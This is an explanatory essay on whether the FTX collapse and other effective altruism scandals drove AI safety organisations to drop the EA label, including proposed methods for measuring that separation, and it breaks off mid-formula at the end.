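# Did scandals cause AI safety to separate from the effective altruism brand?

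## Background: effective altruism, AI safety and the scandals

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and the name also covers the community and organisations built around that aim. AI safety is research, policy and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. From roughly 2013 to 2022 the two shared so many people and donors that an outsider could easily mistake them for a single movement. Since then many AI safety organisations, recruiters and prominent researchers have stopped using the EA name. EA meanwhile went through several scandals. The largest was the November 2022 bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading EA donor. The scandals may have driven AI safety away from EA, but much else happened in AI during those years, and some of it might have caused the same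 separation without them.

### How the two became joined

EA started with charity. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance and could not find good data on which charities were effective, set up the charity evaluator GiveWell. Two years later the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the movement's name comes from a 2011 vote in which 17 people chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" for a new umbrella charity, and the phrase caught on although the founders had not meant the charity to be a public presence. Today the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences, supports hundreds of student and city groups and moderates its online forum.

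Effective altruists are distinctive in looking for problems that are large, tractable (more effort would help) and neglected by others. Malaria is the standard example. *Effective altruism in depth*, CEA's online introduction, puts the cost of saving a child's life with treated bednets at about $5,500, while governments in rich countries will often spend over $1 million to save one. Effective altruists also try to be impartial, which for many of them means counting animals and future generations as well as people in distant countries. AI is a candidate by the same reasoning. If a future system escaped human control, the harm would fall on everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later, and for years hardly anybody worked on preventing it. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, strengthens the case.

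Worry about AI is older than EA. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and MIRI turned to the risks in 2005. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how this small field, at first funded by a few private donors, merged with EA. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates closer contact between the two to 2013. MIRI staff also attended the first EA Summit that year, a week-long gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many effective altruists that AI risk mattered. In the first survey of the movement, also in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, but 54% already supported work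 on at least one of AI risk, existential risk and the far future.

Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power in 2015 and 2016 from MIRI's circle towards newer people from EA, especially Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda, and each led OpenAI's safety team for a time. Amodei then left to start Anthropic, and Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the fund of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its AI programme had given $330 million by 2023. That money paid for conferences, fellowships and the training of young researchers, and sustained MIRI and FHI. Elon Musk and others also gave money, including Musk's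 $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, but Open Philanthropy quickly became the field's main grantmaker.

EA depended less on AI safety than AI safety did on EA. According to the EA Forum's figures, 34.3% of EA funding in 2022 went to work on the long-term future and existential risk, of which AI is only a part. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has received much more money than AI for many years.

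AI safety and EA recruited through the same channels. TIME reported that more than 6,000 people attended EA's global conferences in 2022 and that the movement had at least 371 active chapters. *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, by Scott and Wall-Feng, describes how this worked at Harvard. Newcomers to the undergraduate EA group took a seven-week course that covered global health, animal welfare and longtermism. But Zazie Huml, who later led the group's global health work, found "no major initiative" in that area on joining and remembered the group as "only focused on longtermism and AI". In 2022 two students founded a separate Harvard AI Safety Team. It was not an EA organisation, but many members of the EA group worked with it and EA philanthropies helped fund it.

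Global health and animal welfare had movements of their own before EA existed. Development economists, for instance, had been running randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes since the 1990s. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a post by an effective altruist who saw EA and AI safety as closely joined "up until 2022ish", compared EA's $400 million of spending on global health in 2021 with the nearly $70 billion that the world spent on development assistance for health. EA's share was well under 1%. People in global health who tired of EA could therefore continue their careers with other employers, donors and conferences, while people in AI safety had far fewer alternatives.

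Another commenter on the post concluded that "AI safety grew up inside EA", and compared EA to a university, which people leave once they have found what they want to do. On this view, a separation was always likely, and AI safety was just late to leave. MIRI and FHI complicate this account a little because they were founded before EA, but both were small when EA arrived, and most of the field's growth came afterwards.

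### The scandals

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the best-known practitioner of "earning to give", taking a highly paid job in order to donate the proceeds. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which backed work on the long-term future. The fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. The upper figure is about three times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI risk over some seven years, though the Future Fund also supported other causes.

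The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. Its team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and other signatories wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the money. Prosecutors later established that Bankman-Fried had taken more than $8 billion of customers' deposits from 2019 onwards (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*). A jury convicted him on seven counts in 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried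 loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*).

The collapse of FTX removed a very large funder and disgraced Sam Bankman-Fried, whom the public knew as the face of EA. Losing the money might have led AI safety groups to look for donors not identified with EA, even if nobody had felt embarrassed. Only the disgrace gave them a direct reason to stop using the term "effective altruism".

Two months later, on 9 January 2023, Bostrom published *Apology for an Old Email*, about an email containing a racial slur. He had sent it 26 years earlier to the Extropians list, an unmoderated forum for talk about future technology. He wrote that somebody was searching the archives and that he wanted to publish the worst of it first. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but left to others the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability. Oxford University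 investigated and told him on 10 August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and that it thought the apology was sincere.

In February 2023 TIME, which had interviewed more than 30 people, published allegations by seven women connected with EA of sexual misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to assault. The women partly blamed EA, citing its overwhelmingly male membership and the overlap between work, housing and romance. Julia Wise, who handles such complaints at CEA, said that she received roughly 20 a year, some of them about no more than uncomfortable remarks, and asked how much of the problem was due to EA and how much to the Bay Area or society at large. It was hard to tell whether the rate was unusual, because the movement has no membership list. Press reports in March made similar allegations about the rationalists, an overlapping community that formed around Yudkowsky's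 writings on clear thinking.

An AI safety group could distance itself somewhat from Bankman-Fried by dropping the effective altruism name, but this would help less with the other scandals. Bostrom wrote his email well over a decade before anyone coined the term "effective altruism", and his reputation rested on the study of existential risk, so leaving EA would do little to shed the association with him. Much of the conduct that TIME described took place in a Bay Area scene where effective altruists, rationalists and AI researchers shared houses, and a new label would not have changed those living arrangements. If damage to reputation explains the separation, FTX probably accounts for most of it.

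On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA, and critics blamed the movement. The affair harmed EA, but it is a borderline case among the scandals because it was a governance dispute and did not depend on allegations of fraud or abuse by an effective altruist. The company's rules allowed the directors to dismiss Altman, and the quarrel was about whether they had used that power well.

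The scandals end in early 2023 if "scandal" means misconduct, but run to November 2023 if it means anything that made EA look bad, since that includes the board crisis. People who deal with governments and companies also learned from the crisis that an EA connection could be a liability, so counting it as a scandal shifts evidence from one explanation of the separation to another.

### What "caused" could mean

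The scandal explanation is the claim that the FTX collapse and the misconduct cases caused the separation. People can mean at least three things by it.

People who say the scandals caused the separation may mean that without them, AI safety would still be recruiting through EA and using its name. This is a strong claim, because it requires that the other pressures would not have been enough to cause a separation. A more modest claim is that the scandals hastened a separation that was coming anyway, so that an organisation dropped the name in, say, 2023 instead of 2027. A third possibility is that the scandals changed how specialists left. Specialists can say openly that they came out of EA and now work only on AI, or they can deny that they ever had much to do with it. Amodei, whom the eNCA article counts as a key figure in EA's early days, now distances himself from the movement. The scandals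 could explain why he does this, though there are other possible explanations.

It is consistent to believe both that AI safety didn't need the scandals to separate from effective altruism and that the scandals made people quicker to leave and less willing to say they came from it. Evidence that AI safety was already drifting away before November 2022 would be strong evidence that the scandals weren't necessary, but it would say little about whether they affected how quickly or openly people left.

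All three claims depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the supposed cause. Effective altruists often use this idea. In Scott and Wall-Feng's example, a volunteer at a well-staffed soup kitchen changes very little, because someone else would have served the soup. FTX, though conspicuous, may also have changed little if something else would have pulled AI safety out of EA by now. Confounding, or mistaking the effect of one factor for the effect of another that accompanies it, is a clear risk here because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX went bankrupt.

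Four other explanations rival the scandal explanation. The mainstreaming explanation is that AI safety no longer needed EA once ChatGPT and later systems had made AI risk a common concern. The policy explanation is that any movement label, especially EA's, is a disadvantage when working with governments. The funding and student-group explanation is that money and recruitment aimed directly at AI safety built a field with its own name. The academic explanation is that machine learning researchers took up safety for their own reasons, which reduced EA's share of the field.

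## Deciding what counts as separation and measuring it

AI safety could separate from EA in some ways and not in others. A researcher might find her job at an EA conference, stop calling herself an effective altruist in 2023 and still live on a grant from an EA-linked foundation in 2026. She would have left EA by self-description but not by funding. It is clearer to measure five things separately: what people call themselves, how organisations describe themselves, which channels bring in recruits, who funds the work, and who works with whom.

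### The five parts of separation

To learn what people call themselves, a researcher would ideally ask the same few hundred AI safety workers every year whether they consider themselves effective altruists, choosing them from a source unconnected with EA, such as the author lists of safety papers. EA's own surveys are a poor substitute. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reasonably use one from 2024 to describe the age, sex and politics of effective altruists, but people who have given up the name have little reason to fill in such a survey. Press interviews are also a poor substitute, because journalists mostly interview famous people, who have the most to lose from an unpopular label.

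The survey should also ask about beliefs and habits, because someone can stop calling themselves an effective altruist and still give away a tenth of their income. Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended the EA Global conference in New York in October 2026, told the news agency AFP, in an article eNCA republished, that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". If Wijesinghe is right, a fall in the number of people using the name matters less than it seems.

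Organisations are easier to study than people because public archives keep old copies of their websites. The test is whether an organisation applies the label "effective altruism" or "EA" to itself. A change of name may have nothing to do with that label. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, neither name mentioned EA.

To measure recruitment, a researcher would ask new staff how they first heard of AI safety and, separately, what led to their present job. Someone might join an EA student group at 19 and get hired at 25 through a fellowship that has no EA branding. With only one of the two answers, the researcher would miss either EA's part in that career or the growth of specialist channels. Grouping the answers by year of entry also helps, because people who arrived through EA in 2016 may stay in the field for decades, and a total for all staff would change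 slowly even if EA had stopped bringing in new people.

EA conferences were presumably still a recruiting channel in early 2026. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for one in San Francisco that February. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But registrations don't show what share of Anthropic's new staff come through EA, or whether that share is falling.

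The most obvious way to measure who funds AI safety is to calculate the share of each year's grants that comes from EA-linked funders, using a list of those funders fixed in advance. The result depends heavily on whether the total includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. If it does, the EA-linked share could collapse even while every independent non-profit still relied on the same foundation. A careful study would therefore report the share with and without company spending, and count the organisations whose largest donor is EA-linked.

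Philanthropic money has separated very little. In October 2025, the month before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy conceded in a post that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to contribute. Transformer, an AI news site that quotes the post, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. A reader who judged such organisations by their names alone would miss the connection.

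Staff networks are the hardest to measure. One could record job moves, board seats and co-authored papers, then compare the number of links between EA organisations and AI safety organisations with the number expected if people moved at random. The known cases are individual moves. Anthropic hired Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, in January 2025, as a spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2025). Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced a similar move that November in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had joined the foundation full-time in 2019 and later led its research into the beliefs behind its priorities. He was leaving to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

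Such moves are hard to classify. An experienced researcher's move from an EA-linked foundation to Anthropic looks like separation because the foundation lost them, but they also brought years of friendships and working relationships in EA to Anthropic. Classifying these moves would require following people for several years afterward to see whether they went on hiring, funding and writing with their old colleagues. Two senior people are also too few to establish a rate, although Nolan and Forlini describe a general pattern of effective altruists going to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety.

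EA has not lost interest in AI either. In the AFP article that eNCA republished in November 2026, Zachary Robinson of CEA says that AI safety gets more emphasis in the movement than any other cause. He added, "I think it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and pointed to the larger sums that go to global health. These statements are consistent because emphasis and funding are different measures. If AI safety grows faster than EA, the share of effective altruists who work on AI can rise while the share of AI safety workers who are effective altruists falls.

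### Anthropic and the EA label

Anthropic is the most disputed case because its leaders decline the EA label, yet its ties to EA are unusually well documented. In a March 2025 Wired profile of the company, Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology", and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles Claude is meant to follow, had met effective altruists at Anthropic but said EA was "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) still cited both remarks as the company's side of the story 18 months later.

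Critics, many of them effective altruists, replied with a long list of ties. Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Dario had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog. He had also shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano while he and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Daniela is married to Karnofsky, and their 2017 wedding website described both as "excited about effective altruism", though others in the discussion thought it unfair to quote a wedding website. Askell was formerly married to William MacAskill, one of EA's founders.

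The critics also looked at money and control. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Anthropic*, Jaan Tallinn led the company's first investment round of $124 million, in which Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, joined by his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has considerable power over the company. Its members at the time were Robinson, Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl, who runs Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has supported for years.

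These ties vary considerably in strength. Bahl worked in global health before EA existed. One defender of the company argued that a charity with Catholic donors is not necessarily Catholic. A marriage is evidence that someone knows about EA, but only weak evidence that they belong to it. The best evidence that the label had some acceptance among the founders is a 2019 blog post by another co-founder, Ben Mann, titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", which Transformer found.

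An Anthropic employee who joined the argument took a middle position. This employee identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did too, and thought the company was far more influenced by EA than almost any other large firm, but far less than an actual EA organisation. Defenders also pointed out that Wired's reporter had described several of the ties just before the quotations, so someone who read the whole article was unlikely to think there were none.

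Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of separation as one. Daniela Amodei's "I don't identify with that terminology" is about what she calls herself, so a list of investors and trustees can't refute it. Askell's remark is about the organisation, so that list and the testimony of colleagues are relevant. Whether "effective altruism" is an outdated term depends on how other people talk. CEA was running large conferences under that name when Amodei called it outdated, and it still runs them. Her claim not to be an expert annoyed critics the most, because she was married to Holden Karnofsky.

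Amodei later gave TIME a softer answer, comparing her position to that of people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation. She still declined the label, but she now acknowledged sharing some ideas with effective altruists, which she had not done in her remarks to Wired. A commenter on the EA Forum who compared the two interviews called this "a notable change". Other readers thought only her public relations had changed.

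In the same article, TIME's reporters wrote that the Amodeis had never publicly embraced the EA label. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, likewise wrote that neither of them has identified as an effective altruist. If that is right, they cannot have publicly dropped the label after a scandal. But how firmly they disown it may have changed, which bears on the more limited claim that the scandals made people less willing to say they came from EA. The wedding website doesn't fit neatly with either view, because sharing excitement about an idea with one's guests falls somewhere between private sympathy and a public identity.

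By September 2026 Anthropic was working to distance itself from EA, according to Curi and Caputo, and Dario Amodei had insisted to interviewers that he was not a member. He had a new reason to keep his distance, because a memo circulating in the White House that week named him as one of the people who built the EA network. But the co-founders' donations may soon connect the company with EA again. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued the pledges at about $37.8 billion, assuming Anthropic went public at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away in its history. The founders can give the money to any cause they like, and they may not keep the pledge. But if even a modest part goes to charities that effective altruists recommend, people who decline the EA label will be among EA's largest donors.

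### Coding archived websites

Anthropic is a single, atypical company. To find out whether AI safety organisations in general stopped using the EA label, a researcher could collect archived copies of their websites and sort each copy into a category by fixed rules.

The hardest step is choosing the organisations. A current directory of AI safety groups leaves out every group that has closed, so looking up the old websites of the groups it lists can give a misleading result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 organisations existed in 2022 and 20 of them used the EA label. Ten closed by 2026, including eight that had used the label, and the rest changed nothing. The true share fell from 50% (20 of 40) to 40% (12 of 30). A researcher who started from the 2026 directory would find that 12 of the 30 survivors used the label in both years, and would report no change. This survivor bias could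 easily matter here because the loss of FTX's money may have closed EA-branded projects in particular. The FTX Future Fund itself is missing from any current list of funders.

The remedy is to build a separate list of organisations for each year from documents written in that year, such as grant databases, job boards and old directories. Some of these should come from funders and universities outside EA. Otherwise the early lists will consist mostly of groups that effective altruists already knew, and use of the EA label will appear to decline because the researcher searched more widely for the later lists. If the lists are too long to code in full, the researcher can sample at random within each type of organisation, such as research, policy or training, so that a boom in one type doesn't distort the result.

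Sensible dates to check would be every 1 October from 2018 to 2026, plus every three months from 2022 to the end of 2024. The early years would show whether use of the label was already changing before the supposed cause. The researcher should use the archived copy closest to each date and, if there is none within 60 days, record the organisation as missing, never as "no label". For each date the researcher would read the same pages: the home page, the account of the organisation's mission and history, the staff list, and any questions and answers.

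Coders then need rules for deciding what counts as using the label. Here is one workable set.

| Code | What the coder finds on the site | Counts as using the EA label? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The organisation calls itself an EA organisation, or has EA in its name | Yes |
| 2 | The organisation describes its work as guided by EA, or as a service to the EA community | Yes, but report results with and without these |
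| 1 | EA appears only in a staff biography, a list of donors or a link | No |
| 0 | EA does not appear | No |
| D | The organisation denies or plays down a connection with EA | No, and count these separately |

Code D is worth having because it distinguishes denial from silence. A group that has never had much to do with EA usually won't mention it, while a group that denies a connection probably thinks its visitors suspect one.

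A few awkward cases need to be settled beforehand. An organisation that changes its name but keeps its staff counts as the same organisation. A project that leaves its parent and sets up alone counts as a new one, with a note of where it came from. Website redesigns are harder to interpret, because many organisations shorten their sites as they grow and may cut the paragraph about EA along with the rest of their history. Coders can check for this by recording the length of the text. If only the mention of EA has gone from a long account of how the organisation began, somebody probably removed it on purpose.

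Two people should code every page independently, with dates hidden where possible, since a coder who expects the label to disappear after November 2022 may wrongly record it as absent from later pages. Their raw rate of agreement will overstate their reliability, because two people who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the proportion of pages on which the coders agree and *c* is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. If each coder finds the label on 30% of pages, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76, which is respectable, though some coding rules would still need tightening.

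All this would measure only public self-description. An organisation might remove mentions of EA from its website but keep them in every grant application, and only interviews or leaked documents would reveal this.

### New organisations and rebranding

Even if every website is coded correctly, the overall share of AI safety organisations using the EA label can mislead, because it can fall without any organisation dropping the label. In an invented example, 20 of 40 organisations use the label in 2022. By 2026 all 20 still use it, but 80 new organisations have appeared that never did, so the share has fallen from 50% to 17% (20 of 120).

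Now suppose that no new organisations appear and 13 of the original 20 remove EA from their websites. The share falls to 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. A graph of the share would look almost identical in both cases, even though most of the label's users gave it up in the second case and nobody changed their mind about it in the first.

A researcher can tell them apart by splitting the change in the share into three parts:

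change in share = (*C*₁ − *C*₀) + *w*(*E* − *C*₁) + *x*(*C*₀ − *X*)

*C*₀ and *C*₁ are the shares using the label in 2022 and 2026 among organisations that existed in both years, so *C*₁ − *C*₀ is the effect of rebranding. *E* is the share using the label among new organisations, and *w* is the proportion of 2026 organisations that are new. *X* is the share using the label in 2022 among organisations that later closed, and *x* is the proportion of 2022 organisations that closed. With 80 new organisations, the rebranding term is zero, *w* is two-thirds and *E* is zero, so new entrants account for the entire fall of 33 percentage points. In the earlier example of ten closures, the last term accounts for the entire fall of 10 points.

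Rebranding and new entry tend to have different causes. An organisation that rewrites its website while doing the same work with the same people has usually decided that the label now does it more harm than good. The scandals could have led it to that conclusion, and so could a move into government work. Growth in the number of machine learning researchers who care about safety would give an existing EA group little reason to rename itself, but it would produce new organisations whose founders had never thought of using the label. New money for AI safety or public alarm about ChatGPT would also produce such organisations. A lot of rebranding, concentrated after November 2022, would therefore support the claim that scandal drove AI safety away from EA.

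But new organisations could also avoid the label because of the scandals. Two people who met in an EA student group might start a research institute in 2024 and decide, because of FTX, not to call it an EA organisation, though they would have done so two years earlier. Because the institute never had the label to drop, the formula would count it the same as one founded by two computer science professors who have barely heard of EA. To separate these cases, the researcher would need to look up the founders' backgrounds and, among new organisations whose founders came from EA, compare the share that used the label in 2019, 2021 and 2024. A sharp fall in that share would be evidence that people had begun to avoid the name. If the share was already low in 2019, the founders of 2024 were following an established habit, and FTX could not have reduced the share much further.

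## Dating the separation against its possible causes

If AI safety organisations were already giving up the EA label in the summer of 2022, the FTX collapse that November did not start the shift, though it may have sped it up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of new AI safety organisations used the label in 2019, 54% in 2020, 48% in 2021 and 42% in October 2022. If that decline of six points a year had continued, the share would have been 30% in October 2024. If the actual share was 30%, there would be no extra decline to attribute to FTX, unless the decline would otherwise have levelled off. If it was 15%, something after October 2022 must have more than doubled the rate of decline.

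This test is not conclusive, because people can act on events they expect. Hardly anyone in EA expected FTX to fail, so almost nobody who changed course in July 2022 did so because of its failure. But people in AI safety had been forecasting rapid progress in AI for years, and they could prepare for public alarm about it before ChatGPT existed. Evidence of early separation therefore counts more against the scandal explanation than against the mainstreaming explanation.

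Most of the evidence from before November 2022 consists of arguments by people who wanted to change how they used the label. It includes only a few cases of somebody doing so.

### Claire Zabel's memo

The most important early document is a memo by Claire Zabel (2023), published as *EA and Longtermism*. She wrote it for retreat attendees in July 2022, four months before FTX failed, and published it with light edits on 2 June 2023. Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of EA's longtermist wing, and in the memo she questioned a kind of recruiting that her own team paid for. She presented the memo as her own hypothesis, not Open Philanthropy's position.

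Zabel mainly argued that people can decide to work on preventing existential risks, such as human extinction, without accepting EA or longtermism. Many of her colleagues had been "EA-first". They had started with an interest in doing good by careful reasoning, then considered arguments about the far future, and only then settled on AI or engineered pandemics. They recruited others through the same steps. Zabel thought this was needlessly long, because someone who believes that AI may soon kill them and their family needs no moral philosophy to want to prevent it. She asked readers to imagine waking up in 2022 without their memories and hearing about these risks for the first time. She doubted that they would choose EA as the main way to interest other people in them.

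She thought the EA-first approach had several problems. It put off capable people who found EA too utilitarian or too abstract. Others joined because it looked like an accessible way to be a good person, then were disappointed to find it elitist in places. She also found it "a bit dicey", in terms of honesty, to introduce students to EA in general while expecting them to end up working on AI. The shared name also tied together people with incompatible needs, such as those who wanted to talk freely about insect sentience and those who had to look respectable to the US government.

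Some effective altruists in global health and animal welfare felt, conversely, that the existential risk people were harming *their* reputations and taking over their conferences, and Zabel thought that "more specialization and brand separation might help". This was a reason to separate the brands at a time when AI risk was the source of the embarrassment.

Zabel conceded that her case would have been much weaker in 2012. Since then, AI had visibly improved and more credible people had argued that it was dangerous. Covid-19 had made man-made pandemics easier to imagine and had shown how badly respected institutions could handle a crisis. She predicted that if powerful AI began to seem close, especially after "warning shots", recruiting through EA would look increasingly convoluted.

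She also gave counterarguments. She thought the strongest was that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on existential risk from AI or biology who had been drawn in by existential risk alone, while a surprisingly large share had come through EA. She also argued that EA had likable ideas and more accessible success stories, particularly in helping the global poor. Some of her readers wanted people with altruistic and cosmopolitan values to help build transformative technology. Others thought "existential risk" was an unnatural category and preferred recruiting directly into AI safety or biosecurity, which she agreed should happen to some extent.

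Her proposal was therefore modest. She wanted more courses, events and groups about existential risk or AI safety, and a "medium-sized reallocation" of effort away from EA recruiting for a few years. She explicitly rejected the idea that people should stop recruiting through EA or using the term.

When Zabel published the memo, she added updates in square brackets, none of which mentions FTX. She wrote that her strongest counterargument had seemed more true in 2022 than in 2023, so she had presumably begun to meet people who came in through existential risk alone. She wrote that the point about AI progress was much more true in 2023 and now seemed to her a stronger consideration than all the others. She also said that she held most of her conclusions more strongly than before.

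One sentence without brackets is harder to date. Zabel wrote that the "PR gap" between EA and existential risk, which had once favoured EA, "has closed a lot over the last year". That year ended before the scandals if she wrote the sentence in July 2022, but if she added it in 2023, the year included the FTX collapse, Bostrom's email and the TIME allegations, as well as the release of ChatGPT. The original memo would show whether the sentence was there in 2022, and people who attended the retreat may still have a copy.

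Whenever that sentence was written, most of the memo is strong evidence that, before any of the scandals, an influential funder wanted AI safety to recruit under other names. It is weaker evidence of how many people agreed with her, although she said she referred to the memo frequently.

### Objections to the name before FTX

Other people had been making parts of Zabel's argument in public. In *Post 45* (11 February 2022), Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, urged effective altruists to simplify their pitches. He argued that two claims were enough to justify most of what EA recommended: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. He was sceptical of total utilitarianism and didn't really identify as a longtermist, but he thought this made almost no difference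 to what he should work on. His simpler pitch was still meant to introduce people to EA. He hoped newcomers would learn to compare causes with an open mind, and he worried that a movement built only around AI and pandemics might miss the next important problem.

Two months later, on 6 April, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) objected to a different word, "long-termism", in *“Long-termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He noticed that it was taking up more and more of EA's branding, and cited the FTX Future Fund as one example. He thought it was a poor way to talk to non-philosophers about AI, which on the forecasts he cited had a 50% chance of becoming transformative by 2052. People under about 50 might be killed by it themselves, so he saw no need to bring up their descendants in the year 30,000.

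MacAskill replied to Alexander around the time he was launching *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism. He was not convinced that existential risk was a better message than longtermism. In tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA, the educated public reacted about equally well to both ideas, and AI ranked near the bottom of a list of about ten risks that governments should prepare for. In his experience, many people hated the idea of AI risk and dismissed it as a "tech bro issue" or doomsday cultism. He also feared that people recruited on fear of AI alone might decide that the benefits outweighed the danger and try to speed up AI development. If MacAskill was right about public opinion, an AI safety group that cared only about its image had little reason in mid-2022 to switch its message from future generations to AI.

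Neither Nanda nor Alexander wanted AI safety to leave EA. An EA Forum post of 31 August 2022, one of many that link to Alexander's, came closer. Its title called effective altruism "no longer the right name for the movement", and the post argued that existential risk should have a movement of its own. One commenter wanted to keep a route from EA into existential risk, and cited Sam Bankman-Fried as someone who had taken it. His company FTX collapsed ten weeks after the post, and he would no longer have been a persuasive example.

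Reluctance to call *oneself* an effective altruist is much older. On 16 October 2014 Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, advised people in the movement to avoid the term in *Effective altruism is a question (not an ideology)*. She wrote that a feminist has an answer to whether men and women should be equal, whereas EA is only the question of how to do the most good. She also objected to the grammar, saying that "I am an effective altruist" sounds like a boast that one's altruism works, while "feminist" merely identifies someone. She suggested "aspiring effective altruist" or "interested in Effective Altruism" instead.

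Many people followed this norm or arrived at it independently. In *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"*, Jonas Vollmer (2021) reported that about half the participants at a 2019 forum for EA leaders did not identify as effective altruists, although they were happy to call themselves feminists, utilitarians or atheists. Vollmer ran EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, and was interested in removing "EA" from its name. City officials in Zurich had asked him why he considered them "ineffective". One commenter on his post recalled that the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford was originally going to be called the "EA Institute", but its founders needed a name that sounded more academically respectable. Another commenter had considered renaming the whole community "global priorities" while working for CEA in 2015, but decided against it.

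Vollmer's figure surprised Richard Ngo (2021), who asked on the EA Forum, *What are your main reservations about identifying as an effective altruist?* As an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute, Ngo had already noticed that many people there didn't identify with EA. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, answered that the movement struck him as too keen on prestige and power, and too hostile to anything that might pose a PR risk. He was reluctant to use the label partly because effective altruists worried so much about their image.

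About half of the EA leaders at a 2019 forum declined the EA label, so a researcher who finds that half of senior AI safety people decline it in 2026 should hesitate before blaming FTX. The forum's participants were not a sample of AI safety workers, but one would expect them to be especially attached to EA. To show that the scandals had an effect, the researcher would need to find that refusals became more common or that people's reasons changed. "I had very little to do with those people" would be a new reason, unlike the one Toner gave in 2014, "I prefer to think of it as a question."

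Of these older objections, Zabel's counts more against the scandal explanation than Toner's and Vollmer's, because it gives people in AI safety a reason to separate that people in global health don't share. Toner and Vollmer worried that the name sounds smug, which applies as much to a malaria charity as to an AI lab.

### Nineteen days between FTX and ChatGPT

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later, on 30 November. A researcher who compares archived websites from 1 October 2022 and 1 January 2023 cannot separate the effects of the two events by timing alone, because both happened between those dates. Annual surveys and quarterly grant totals have the same limitation.

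A simple model makes the difficulty exact. Let *y* be the share of organisations using the label at time *t*, and write

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *fF* + *cC*

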